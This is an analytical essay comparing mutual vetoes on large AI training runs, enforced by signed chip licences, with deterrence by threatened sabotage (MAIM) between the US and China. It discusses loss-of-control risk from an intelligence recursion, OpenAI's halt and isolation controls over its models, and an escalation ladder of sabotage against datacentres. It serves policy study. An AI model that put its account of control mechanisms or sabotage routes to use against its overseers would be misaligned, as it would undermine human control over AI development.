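# Mutual vetoes on AI training compared with deterrence by threatened sabotage

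## Two ways for rival states to stop each other's largest AI training runs

The most capable AI systems come from a small number of very large computations, called training runs. Two states that distrust each other, at present the United States and China, may each want a way to stop the other's runs. Researchers have proposed two. Under a mutual veto, the states agree that neither will start a run above a certain size until both have approved it. Under threatened sabotage, which requires no agreement, each state lets the other know that it will disable any project that goes too far. The best-known version of this threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. The mutual veto is still a proposal, whereas their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that MAIM already describes relations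 between the AI powers.

### What a training run needs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Developers choose the model's general design, then pass enormous amounts of text and other data through it while the hardware repeatedly adjusts its "weights", the internal numbers that determine what the model puts out. The finished weights are the product, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as the three technical inputs to training. Training uses more compute than any other step in developing a model.

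Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times counts of 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A "frontier" run is one at or near the largest size yet reached. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier runs has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

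No single machine could do this in a useful time. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same. Developers therefore spread a run over many chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of them for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of comparison. A developer cannot easily use far fewer chips and train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months is a poor use of money, because hardware and methods improve so fast that a run started later on better equipment would overtake it. That limit is economic, so a government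 with a reason to train slowly and quietly might accept the waste.

The chips have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together. One current rack holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary datacentre uses. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and the capacity of roughly 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. A gigawatt site takes around two years to build, and about 3,000 people were working on OpenAI's in Abilene,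 Texas, in July 2025.

All of this gives outsiders ways to interfere with a training run. A state that dominates a step in chipmaking can refuse to sell chips, and chips can carry locks that stop them from running without permission. An attacker can cut the electricity, break the cooling, recruit one of the thousands of people who come and go, or strike the building. Data and algorithms are much harder to block, because whoever loses one copy can use another. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that outsiders can find it, keep people away from it and measure it. They also warn that better algorithms and hardware will weaken any control that relies on compute, and that some specialised models are dangerous without needing much of it.

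Satellite images show a datacentre's chillers, so a rival can find a large site and estimate its capacity, but the images do not show what the chips are doing. A datacentre that trains models can also run finished ones for paying customers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know for certain who is using the compute. It is also uncertain whether large training runs will continue to take place at single sites. In a forecast made before any site had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI expected them to do so for another two years, but called this far from clear.

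### Why a state would fear a rival's run

The fear is mostly about superintelligence and an intelligence recursion. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors and those design theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the idea with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times, nominally matching the labour of a million researchers. They assume a much smaller overall speed-up of tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Nobody has measured these figures, but they show why a state might think a lead of a few months could become permanent.

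A rival that got there first and kept control of its system might come to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this. In the milder one, a state gains weapons that let it subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, such as a cyberweapon that can suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. In the more severe one, which they call a strategic monopoly, nuclear deterrence fails too, perhaps because AI can locate every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or make missile defence work. These weapons are conjecture, but a frightened government could decide to act simply because it can't rule them out while it still has time to stop them. Governments have reasoned this way before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could mature.

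The other fear is that the rival loses control of what it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start a recursion at full speed, even with the best safeguards available, loss of control is "highly likely and the default". Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. They regard loss of control as the default outcome of any superintelligence built soon, and human extinction as its likely result. Many people in the field would put the danger lower. All these judgements are hard to test, because nobody can try out the later stages of a recursion without risking loss of control.

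This is an international matter because the harm would spread beyond the state that took the risk. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in an AI race to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk if the alternative looks like defeat.

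A rival has reason to fear the run whether it fails or succeeds, because a failure may harm everyone and a success may let the state that ran it dominate. That state therefore does little to reassure rivals by promising that it is competent, since competence makes the success they fear more likely.

### One run under each method

A hypothetical example shows how the methods differ. State A has a datacentre with a million H100-equivalents, about the present size of the Abilene site. It plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4's, and hopes the resulting model will be able to do AI research without people. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a million of them perform 10²¹, and the run would take five million seconds, or 58 days, at full speed. Chips in a large run never reach full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the run would take 145 days, from 1 March to 24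 July. State B, which has a smaller AI industry and a capable intelligence service, fears the result.

Suppose first that the two states have a mutual veto over every run above 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips at A's site will not start a job of that size until they verify two signed approvals, one made with A's key and one with B's. In January A files its plan, stating the run's size, site and purpose. B's government decides before the run starts whether to sign, refuse or ask for changes, based on what A has declared and what B's inspectors can confirm. If B does nothing, whether because its officials disagree or because they haven't dealt with the filing, the chips will still be idle on 1 March. B's own large runs need A's signature in the same way.

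An approval need not last for the whole run. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that must obtain fresh cryptographic signatures at regular intervals or cease to work. They have smuggled chips in mind, but a veto could borrow the device, and B could then stop the run in May by declining to renew. A joint off-switch, by contrast, lets a project run until one party, or an agreed number of parties, halts it, so that inaction leaves it running. (Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly, for the whole technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development on demand.)

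If there is no agreement, A starts the run on 1 March without asking anyone. B has watched the chillers go up for two years, but it has to learn by espionage what the site is for, whether the run has begun and how far it has got. It then has to decide whether this is the kind of project it has threatened to stop, and choose a maiming attack, which might be anything from quiet tampering with the training process to a missile. While the site is under construction, B has plenty of time to act but little idea what A will do with the site. By June it may know much more but have only weeks left. If B hesitates or never finds out about the run, the run finishes on 24 July. A then has the weights and can copy them elsewhere, so wrecking the datacentre no longer undoes the run.

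A veto puts the burden of acting on A, which needs something from B before it can proceed, and delay favours B. If B relies on threatened sabotage instead, it has to discover the training run, decide to strike and do so in time, so delay favours A.

### Deterrence, consent and the grounds of comparison

In that story, B sabotages the run because its threat has failed. The threat is meant to deter A, and deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. If A foresees the attack and drops the run, B never has to carry it out.

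Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. In deterrence by denial, A gives up a training run because it expects B to ruin it before it produces a usable model. In deterrence by punishment, A might well be able to finish the run but gives it up because it expects B to damage something else it values, such as its trade or its power grid. Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment, since a nuclear strike would succeed but the victim's reply would make the success worthless. MAIM relies mostly on denial, so the nuclear analogy in its name is looser than it sounds, although Hendrycks and colleagues also mention threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

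A state that threatens sabotage also needs a red line, which is an act that it says, or lets others infer, will trigger its response. B might draw one at a number of FLOP, which it can estimate from the chips at a site and how long they have been running. It might instead draw one at intelligence recursion, which is closer to what it fears but much harder to observe, because B would have to know whether people or AIs are doing the research inside the building. A mutual veto needs a threshold too, but the two states write it down together. For B's threat of sabotage to be credible, A must believe that B can carry it out and would choose to if A crossed the line. A must also believe that B will hold back if A stays within the line, because a state that expects an attack either way has no reason to comply.

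B can stop A's run under either method, but only the veto depends on A's consent. A allowed locks in its chips and inspectors in its buildings, and got the same power over B in return. When B refuses to sign, it is using a right that A granted, which is not an attack. A can take that right back by leaving the agreement and trying to strip out the locks. B's power to sabotage doesn't depend on an agreement, so A can only defend its site, hide it or threaten to hit back. That power lasts as long as B's spies have access, its weapons work and its leaders are willing to use them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a standoff based on threatened sabotage needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, and Barnett and Scher, who prefer the agreed route, admit that theirs is difficult to implement.

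Which method is preferable depends on four questions. The first is whether an attempt to block a run, by refusal or by attack, could escalate into a wider conflict or a war. The second is whether a state determined to race would find the veto or the threat credible. It may doubt that its rival will strike, and may equally doubt that anyone will enforce the requirement for its rival's signature. The third is whether a state has undeclared compute, meaning chips or datacentres it has not disclosed to its rival or to inspectors. In the invented case, B knew where A's site was, but a second site unknown to B would be a problem for both methods. The fourth is whether one method could lead to the other. Barnett and Scher ask what might turn a standoff of threats into an agreement with verification, and suggest exploring credible promises of non-aggression or a sharing of AI's benefits.

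## The case for requiring both states' approval

Supporters of mutual vetoes think no government or company should be able to start the largest training runs alone, because a run could harm people in countries that had no say in it. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an early version of this idea, a "start switch" that several parties control together through digital votes and vetoes. AI chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it. The researchers called the idea speculative and thought only extreme dangers might justify it.

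Supporters of a mutual veto cite the permissive action link as a precedent. This lock keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people act together. It guards against a mistaken or malicious officer, and it shows that a government will accept a shared lock on something it considers dangerous enough. It is a weaker guide to relations between rivals, because the officers who unlock a warhead serve one government, which wants the weapon to work when it gives the order. Under a mutual veto, a government would share control with a rival that may not want the training run to happen at all.

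Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likened this kind of control to distributing a veto, but his keyholders would not include China. His "Secure Chips Agreement" borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies, which control the supply of the best AI chips, would sell them only to states that follow common safety rules. Multiparty control, one of several features in the chips, would discourage smuggling because a diverted chip would be useless without the approvals. China could get the chips by accepting the rules, which Belfield considers an improvement on export controls that cut it off completely. He mentions a US–China arrangement modelled on the START nuclear treaties as a possible further institution but does not develop it.

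The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the proposal that comes closest to a veto between rivals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor. Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can report on the chip's work or block it. Most of the uses the paper lists are milder than a veto, such as proving where a chip is or how much computing went into a model. The paper suggests that if those fail to calm a rivalry, the devices could require several states' approval for large new training runs.

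In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that states might accept mutual vetoes because the balance of power between them can shift. A state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage before it fades. The leading state can promise restraint, but it can break that promise once it is far enough ahead. Rules built into the chips are harder to abandon because changing them requires the other participants' signatures. The lagging state would therefore keep a say in AI development after it had lost the strength to demand one, and the leader would face a rival with less reason to attack. The leader could still leave by making chips without the locks, but only gradually, which would give others a chance to react.

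Petrie and colleagues add that a rule built into the hardware stops a violation directly, whereas inspection only reveals it, and someone must then decide on a punishment. This is probably the idea's most attractive feature for a state that would otherwise have to choose between tolerating a rival's training run and attacking a datacentre.

### A signed run, step by step

Nobody has built such a system, but the proposals are compatible enough to trace how it would handle one training run. In the earlier example, State A wants to use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on a million chips between 1 March and 24 July, and its agreement with State B covers every run above 10²⁷ FLOP.

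The developer first files a request. Belfield, writing about regulation within one country, suggests borrowing the "safety case" from nuclear power, where an operator must make a structured argument that a plant is acceptably safe. A safety case for a training run would set out the capabilities and dangers the developer expects, its protection against theft and its plans for testing the model. Belfield thinks the burden would be modest, since a company does only one or two frontier runs a year and plans them thoroughly anyway. Under a mutual veto, the request would also need a technical description of the job, exact enough for a machine to check against what the chips are doing. Otherwise A could get signatures for one run and carry out another.

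The keyholders then need enough information to make a decision. A's own government can send officials into the company. B's government would want the same access, but the details that reveal whether a run is dangerous also reveal how to copy it. Sastry and colleagues warn that the parties would have to limit this information very carefully. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The guarantee processors could also combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of operations, without giving the exact figure. They could also run B's tests on A's model without showing A the questions or B the weights.

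This does not fully settle what B should do in January, when there is no model to test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which calls the scheme "workload approval", notes that a verifier may find it difficult to judge workloads without substantial access to the developer's algorithms. B might know the exact size of the run and still not know whether the resulting model will be able to do AI research. B could refuse any run it doesn't understand, or sign for a short period and ask for test results before signing again.

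If both governments agree, each signs the job description with its private key, a secret number that it never shares. Every guarantee processor contains the two matching public keys, which the manufacturer loaded during assembly. A public key can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one, so A cannot forge B's signature by taking its chips apart and extracting the keys. If A changes the description after both governments have signed it, the signatures no longer match.

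The processors then check both signatures and let the job begin. They also have to keep count, because A might have understated the run's size or presented it as many small jobs. Each of the million chips will perform only 5 × 10²¹ operations, far below the threshold, so the processors must exchange authenticated records and add them up. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule under which the processors would block any operation that takes a model's total over the limit, including one that merges or builds on earlier results. If A had declared a smaller run to start without B's signature, the total would have reached 10²⁷ after 29 days, and the chips would have stopped on 30 March with a fifth of the work done.

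*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar lock that uses different mechanisms. The chips sign "workload certificates" that record which code and data produced a result, and a licence requirement stops them from running anything that breaks the rules. A limited version of the certificates already exists as open-source software.

A mutual veto assumes that both states trust the mechanism that enforces it, and neither would trust one made by the other. Aarne and Petrie propose putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. Every instruction would pass through both, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, and might have to place one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.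 In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this duplication raises the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. They reject a cheaper swap in which each bloc makes the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because a hidden flaw in the licensing function could let the maker restrict those chips in ways nobody had agreed to.

### What the chips do when no signature arrives

A start key requires B to decide before the run, when it knows least about it. A joint off-switch lets B wait for more information, and most harmless runs would finish without dispute. An off-switch that relies on sending a stop command would be nearly worthless on a rival's territory, because A controls what reaches its chips and could block B's message. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The run stops unless B renews the licence, and A can't forge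 B's permission.

A dependable off-switch is therefore a start key that B has to turn repeatedly. If each licence for A's run lasts 30 days, A needs five of them to get from 1 March to 24 July. B could have a computer sign the renewals automatically until someone intervenes. The run would then continue if B's officials did nothing, as with an ordinary off-switch, but the chips would still stop if the signatures ceased.

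Shorter licences can make A's training run less likely to finish. Suppose that B grants each licence with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of its earlier decisions. If licences last three months, A needs two, and the run has an 81 per cent chance of finishing. If they last 30 days, A needs five, and the chance is 59 per cent. In practice B's decisions would not be independent, since a government that has approved a run in March will probably renew it in April unless it learns something new. Even so, a developer about to spend billions of dollars would want to know on what grounds B may refuse to renew.

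Chips that stop by default would also stop for reasons unrelated to the training run, such as a lost key, a paralysed ministry or a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar problem with their basic design, in which approvers sign rules in the chips' firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) rather than approving individual runs. Every approver must sign each new set of rules, which expires after, say, three months. If talks about the next set failed, all the devices would lock down, so an approver could demand large concessions for its signature. Worse, a state that had secretly found a way to free its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Partly because of this danger, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the risks that led to it.

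Their remedy is to make it easier to extend an existing permission than to obtain a new one. New rules would need every approver's signature, but a majority of approvers, or perhaps only one, could extend the old rules. An approver might abuse this by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly extending the looser ones for some of its own datacentres. To prevent that, each state could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not issue two that conflict.

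This remedy hardly works for a veto between two states, though, because a majority of two approvers is both of them. If one signature is enough to extend a permission, A can extend its own, and B loses its power over the run once the run starts. If an extension needs both signatures, B can still refuse to sign. Any rule in between requires a third approver.

### Two keys or a quorum

Adding keyholders makes it harder for a run to go ahead if all must approve, but not if the agreement lets a run proceed over an objection. If two keyholders each independently approve 90 per cent of runs, both approve 81 per cent. With five such keyholders, all five approve 59 per cent. If any four of the five are enough, 92 per cent of runs go ahead, because this adds the 33 per cent with exactly one objector.

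A quorum also does fairly well at catching bad runs. Suppose that a run really is dangerous and that each approver, judging independently, has a 30 per cent chance of missing the danger and signing. These are invented numbers, but they show the trade-off:

| Signatures needed | Ordinary runs approved | Dangerous runs approved | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 81% | 9% | 1 |
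| Five of five | 59% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Four of five | 92% | 3% | 2 |

On these assumptions, requiring four of five approvals is better than requiring two of two. It lets more ordinary runs through and stops more dangerous ones, since a dangerous run goes ahead only if four people or governments make the same mistake.

The arithmetic does not account for alliances. If the three extra keyholders were American allies, they and the United States could approve a run over China's objection, and China would have no veto. Aarne and Petrie expect any major state to anticipate this and bargain for enough votes to block a decision alone. If a decision takes *k* votes out of *n*, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1. For example, the United States and China could have two votes each and three other states one each, with six of the seven votes required for approval. The United States or China could then block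 a run alone, but a smaller state would need another state's help.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A's government will normally sign a run that it wants, so under a two-key agreement A's chance of approval is close to B's approval rate. (A's signature still matters, because the developer may be a private company that A's government wants to restrain.) Nobody knows what B's rate would be. A rival that is losing the race has a motive to refuse everything, and if B signed only one run in five, no voting rule that preserved its veto could get A more than that. B's need for A's signature on its own runs might restrain it. This works best when both states have large runs planned, because a state with little to lose from a general halt would lose little by refusing.

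### The defence of veto power

Most of the safeguards above treat an approver's power to halt everything as a defect, but Aarne and Petrie also consider whether it might be desirable. They argue that if advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, requiring all the major parties to consent to its development could be justified. They add that some people might welcome the leverage this gives each state, which could use it to insist on stronger safety measures or a fairer share of the benefits.

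Sastry and colleagues are more torn. They grant that requiring joint approval for a training run spreads power by making it harder for one actor to impose enormous risks on others. But they think it could also concentrate enormous power in each party with a veto, and they point to well-meant arrangements elsewhere that gave many stakeholders a right to object and ended up blocking the goals they were meant to serve. The disagreement is over how bad a mistaken approval would be compared with a mistaken refusal. Someone who thinks a single run could end in catastrophe will accept many lost or delayed runs, while someone who expects large runs to produce medicines and cheap energy at a manageable risk will consider those losses much too great.

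Aarne and Petrie try to make a veto less damaging by separating research chips from deployment chips. The veto would cover chips that developers use to create new models. Chips that run finished models for customers would need no continuing approval, but rules would prevent their use for AI research. B could then block A's next model without switching off the AI that A's hospitals and banks already depend on. Because B could refuse without appearing to attack A's economy, a refusal would be less provocative, and A would probably find it easier to believe that B would refuse.

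The rules for deployment chips could also serve as a fallback for all other chips. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. When a licence expires, the chip returns to a limited set of permitted uses instead of shutting down. These include any small-scale computing in a cluster whose outside connections are too slow for it to join a larger cluster. They also include specific jobs that the authorities have signed as permanently safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

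A fallback of this kind would be hard to build. Petrie and colleagues point out that nobody could reliably force owners to update it, so any loophole would be permanent. A model on the approved list might turn out years later to be more dangerous than anyone realised, and if states could add to the list on their own, they could undermine the agreement. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect only later versions of the technology to include the fallback. They also doubt that it would satisfy a major state for long, because such a state would not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

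Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the boundary between research and deployment may also stop being reliable for regulators, since developers increasingly improve a system's performance by giving it more computing power when it is in use. An intelligence recursion would make this worse because its AI researchers would be finished models, which a state could run on deployment chips, though their experiments in training new models would still need research chips.

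Rules enforced through agreed keys can also go out of date. If every approver must sign each run, the most cautious one can block it, but if every approver must sign each new rule, Aarne and Petrie note, the most risk-tolerant one can block any new restriction. Suppose that better algorithms made runs of 10²⁶ FLOP as dangerous as runs of 10²⁷ had been. B might want a lower threshold, and A could prevent it by not signing. If the old rules had an expiry date, however, A would be left with the fallback once they lapsed. Aarne and Petrie also describe a "ratchet" that avoids the problem by starting with strict rules and only loosening them. The chips would at first block all runs above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Aarne and Petrie can imagine states accepting this after a major accident, but consider it unreasonable in many other circumstances.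 Better algorithms could also eventually make even runs below the initial limit dangerous.

### How close the technology is

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty control of training runs is the only one of the six verification methods rated "speculative". No prototype exists. Nobody has worked out how the parties would manage their keys, including how they would replace one that had been copied or lost, or what the chips should do if a signatory fails to respond. Ansari lists two further gaps: how to choose the signatories and how much delay their approval would add.

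Some of the components are much further along. Ansari describes Petrie's design for a small licence-checking circuit, which needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand copies would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Another design slows a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence runs out, and Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a comparable way. The H100 can prove to a remote party that it is running approved firmware. But Nvidia built that function to protect customers who share a datacentre, and it does not protect the chip against a physical attack. According to Ansari, it also does not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run.

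Ansari relies on an earlier estimate by Aarne and others that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips. If serious work began at the start of 2027, the locks would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari thinks the chance to impose them could disappear between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to spread training over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more hopeful estimate for workload approval, with medium feasibility and a period of two to five years, but that version has a single verifier and so does not address what happens when two governments disagree. All these periods are rough judgements, and a frightened government could speed up the work. Chips without locks, including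 those already in use, would remain a problem however fast the new ones arrived.

A company can already stop its own AI jobs quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also covers output that models generate as part of their own training, which is another sign that research chips would be hard to separate from deployment chips. If Control Room itself fails, model output stops, which is the same default that expiring licences use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, places such controls within a wider set of safeguards that begins with isolated research environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, adds that models train without an internet connection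 and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

Isolation from the internet need not prevent a mutual veto, since someone could carry a signed licence into the building as a file. The obstacle is that OpenAI owns the chips, runs the software and employs the people who decide when to use it. OpenAI could remove Control Room at any time, and no foreign government has a role in the system. A mutual veto would have to stop the same chips when Beijing declined to sign, even if OpenAI and Washington wanted them to keep running.

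## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A mutual veto needs locks that nobody has built and an agreement between two governments that distrust each other. In June 2026, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of a US–China agreement on AI arms control. Supporters of MAIM start with the spies, hackers and missiles that both states already have, and ask how those will affect a race for superintelligence.

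Hendrycks and colleagues made the case for deterrence in March 2025. Critics objected that the threat would be unreliable or would provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, thinks their reply may make the case better than the original paper did.

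### From fear to restraint

States put up with many military disadvantages because these don't threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would, because the rival could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else. They say promises of good behaviour would not help. Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States said its system was for peaceful use. If the owner lost control of the system, even its allies would be in danger, so other states have reason to want the project stopped whether or not the owner can control it.

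Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics, doubt that either country could get far enough ahead for this to matter, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an unbeatable one. In a June 2025 speech that Fortune (2025) reported, Schmidt imagined a competitor six months behind the United States that realises it will never catch up, and said it would have to consider bombing its opponent's datacentres. The argument only requires governments to take the possibility of an unbeatable lead seriously, and the companies building the systems repeatedly tell them to do so.

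The next step in the argument is that large AI projects are easy to find and damage. In a March 2026 interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt described a standard new datacentre as about half a mile long and 500 feet wide, drawing some 400 megawatts. He put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at around $50 billion, roughly the cost of State A's site in the earlier example. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks argues that nobody could build such a project in secret, because satellites would detect it and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

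Hendrycks and Khoja add that the buildings are too large and too hot to put underground easily, that most companies' security is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A could fix some of this, but only by spending time and money it needs for the race. Their assessment of company security is from September 2025 and is already a little old. OpenAI trains without an internet connection to contain its models, which also makes foreign hacking harder.

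Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, suspect that governments may lack the foresight to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands hardly need foresight, because they already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Barnett and Scher list precedents: the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work, the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States did something similar to North Korea's. They add that states have usually done such things in wartime, and that destroying datacentres would be a dramatic escalation from present US–China relations. None of the targets was a nuclear-armed equal of its attacker. These precedents make covert sabotage by Washington or Beijing fairly plausible, but an open attack much less so.

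The last step is that a developer who expects sabotage will hold back. How likely sabotage must be before it does so depends on what else it could do with its money. Suppose that a run meant to start a recursion costs A one unit and is worth ten if it succeeds, and that B has a probability *p* of ruining it. On average, the run is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1 to A. If A's only alternative is to do nothing, A gives up the run only when B's chance of ruining it exceeds 90 per cent. If A could instead spend the unit on ordinary AI research that B would tolerate and that is worth three, A gives up the run once that chance exceeds 70 per cent.

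These numbers are invented, but they help answer an objection from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND research institute, and his colleagues. They argue that a state that halts loses its AI programme, just as it would in an attack, so it might as well carry on. That is a good objection to a threat against all advanced AI, but a weaker one if B threatens only the most dangerous methods, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, because A then has something worthwhile to do instead and something to lose by provoking an attack. The calculation also shows that the threat is weakest when A values success most. If A values success at 100 instead of ten, B needs a better than 97 per cent chance.

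Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it also ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what kind of state they were dealing with.

### A forecast and a recommendation

The MAIM proposal contains both a forecast about what states will do and a recommendation about what they should do, and the word "default" tends to blur the two. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the think tank IAPS, Delaney reads the original paper mainly as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop one another from racing to superintelligence. The recommendation is that governments should accept this situation and maintain it, as the nuclear powers learned to maintain nuclear deterrence.

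The forecast has changed from one statement to the next. The paper's abstract describes MAIM as already in place, but its answers to common questions say only that it may soon exist. In a Time article the same month, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same authors expected MAIM to become the default once nations recognized the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China had been considering anything like it. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption", meaning that frightened states attack when they see fit. They now presented MAIM as a more orderly arrangement that states could develop from the impulse to attack.

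The September version is the easiest to defend. Even if datacentres are vulnerable today, a threat deters only those who expect someone to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, which would be odd if fear of sabotage were already restraining them.

Barnett and Scher come close to accepting the forecast while rejecting the recommendation. They think, with great uncertainty, that a regime of threatened sabotage may be a default, but they still prefer an agreed halt. They would worry even about a perfectly stable standoff, because two states that no longer feared each other might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

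Hendrycks and Khoja's main argument for the recommendation is that critics should compare MAIM with an unmanaged race. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, worries that states cannot see enough of one another's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems are dangerous, but say that they come from the race itself. A state that knew nothing of MAIM would still be afraid and poorly informed, and one with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to waiting. This argument is persuasive if an unmanaged race is the only alternative to MAIM, but a working mutual veto would be another.

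It is also hard to maintain the threat without recommending preparations for an attack. The paper says it analyses maiming attacks and does not advocate them. But the article in Time urged the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattack and its surveillance of rival projects, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told policymakers to put the whole strategy into action. A state can consistently prepare an attack it hopes never to make, but the other state will see some of the preparations.

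### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile acts a state might take in a dispute, ranked from mild to severe. Hendrycks and colleagues begin theirs with espionage, which does no damage but lets B learn whether it has anything to fear. The next step is covert sabotage, in which B secretly spoils A's work so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that is not enough, B can launch overt cyberattacks on a datacentre or the services it depends on, accepting that A will notice. Physical strikes on datacentres come next. The final step is wider hostilities, in which B threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

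Higher rungs are more likely to stop a project and more likely to provoke a response. A hidden act may only delay A's run, but A can ignore it without losing face. A missile strike would certainly be noticed, and A's government would have to answer for having let it happen. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in his conversation with Frazier. He wants the United States to improve its spying and cyberattacks partly so that it never has to consider anything worse.

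The upper rungs of the escalation ladder matter even if B never reaches them, because they discourage A from trying to escape the lower ones. If A spent a fortune keeping hackers out, B could still attack the building from the air. Several imperfect methods can also add up to a strong threat. If B has three ways of disabling a run, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 88 per cent.

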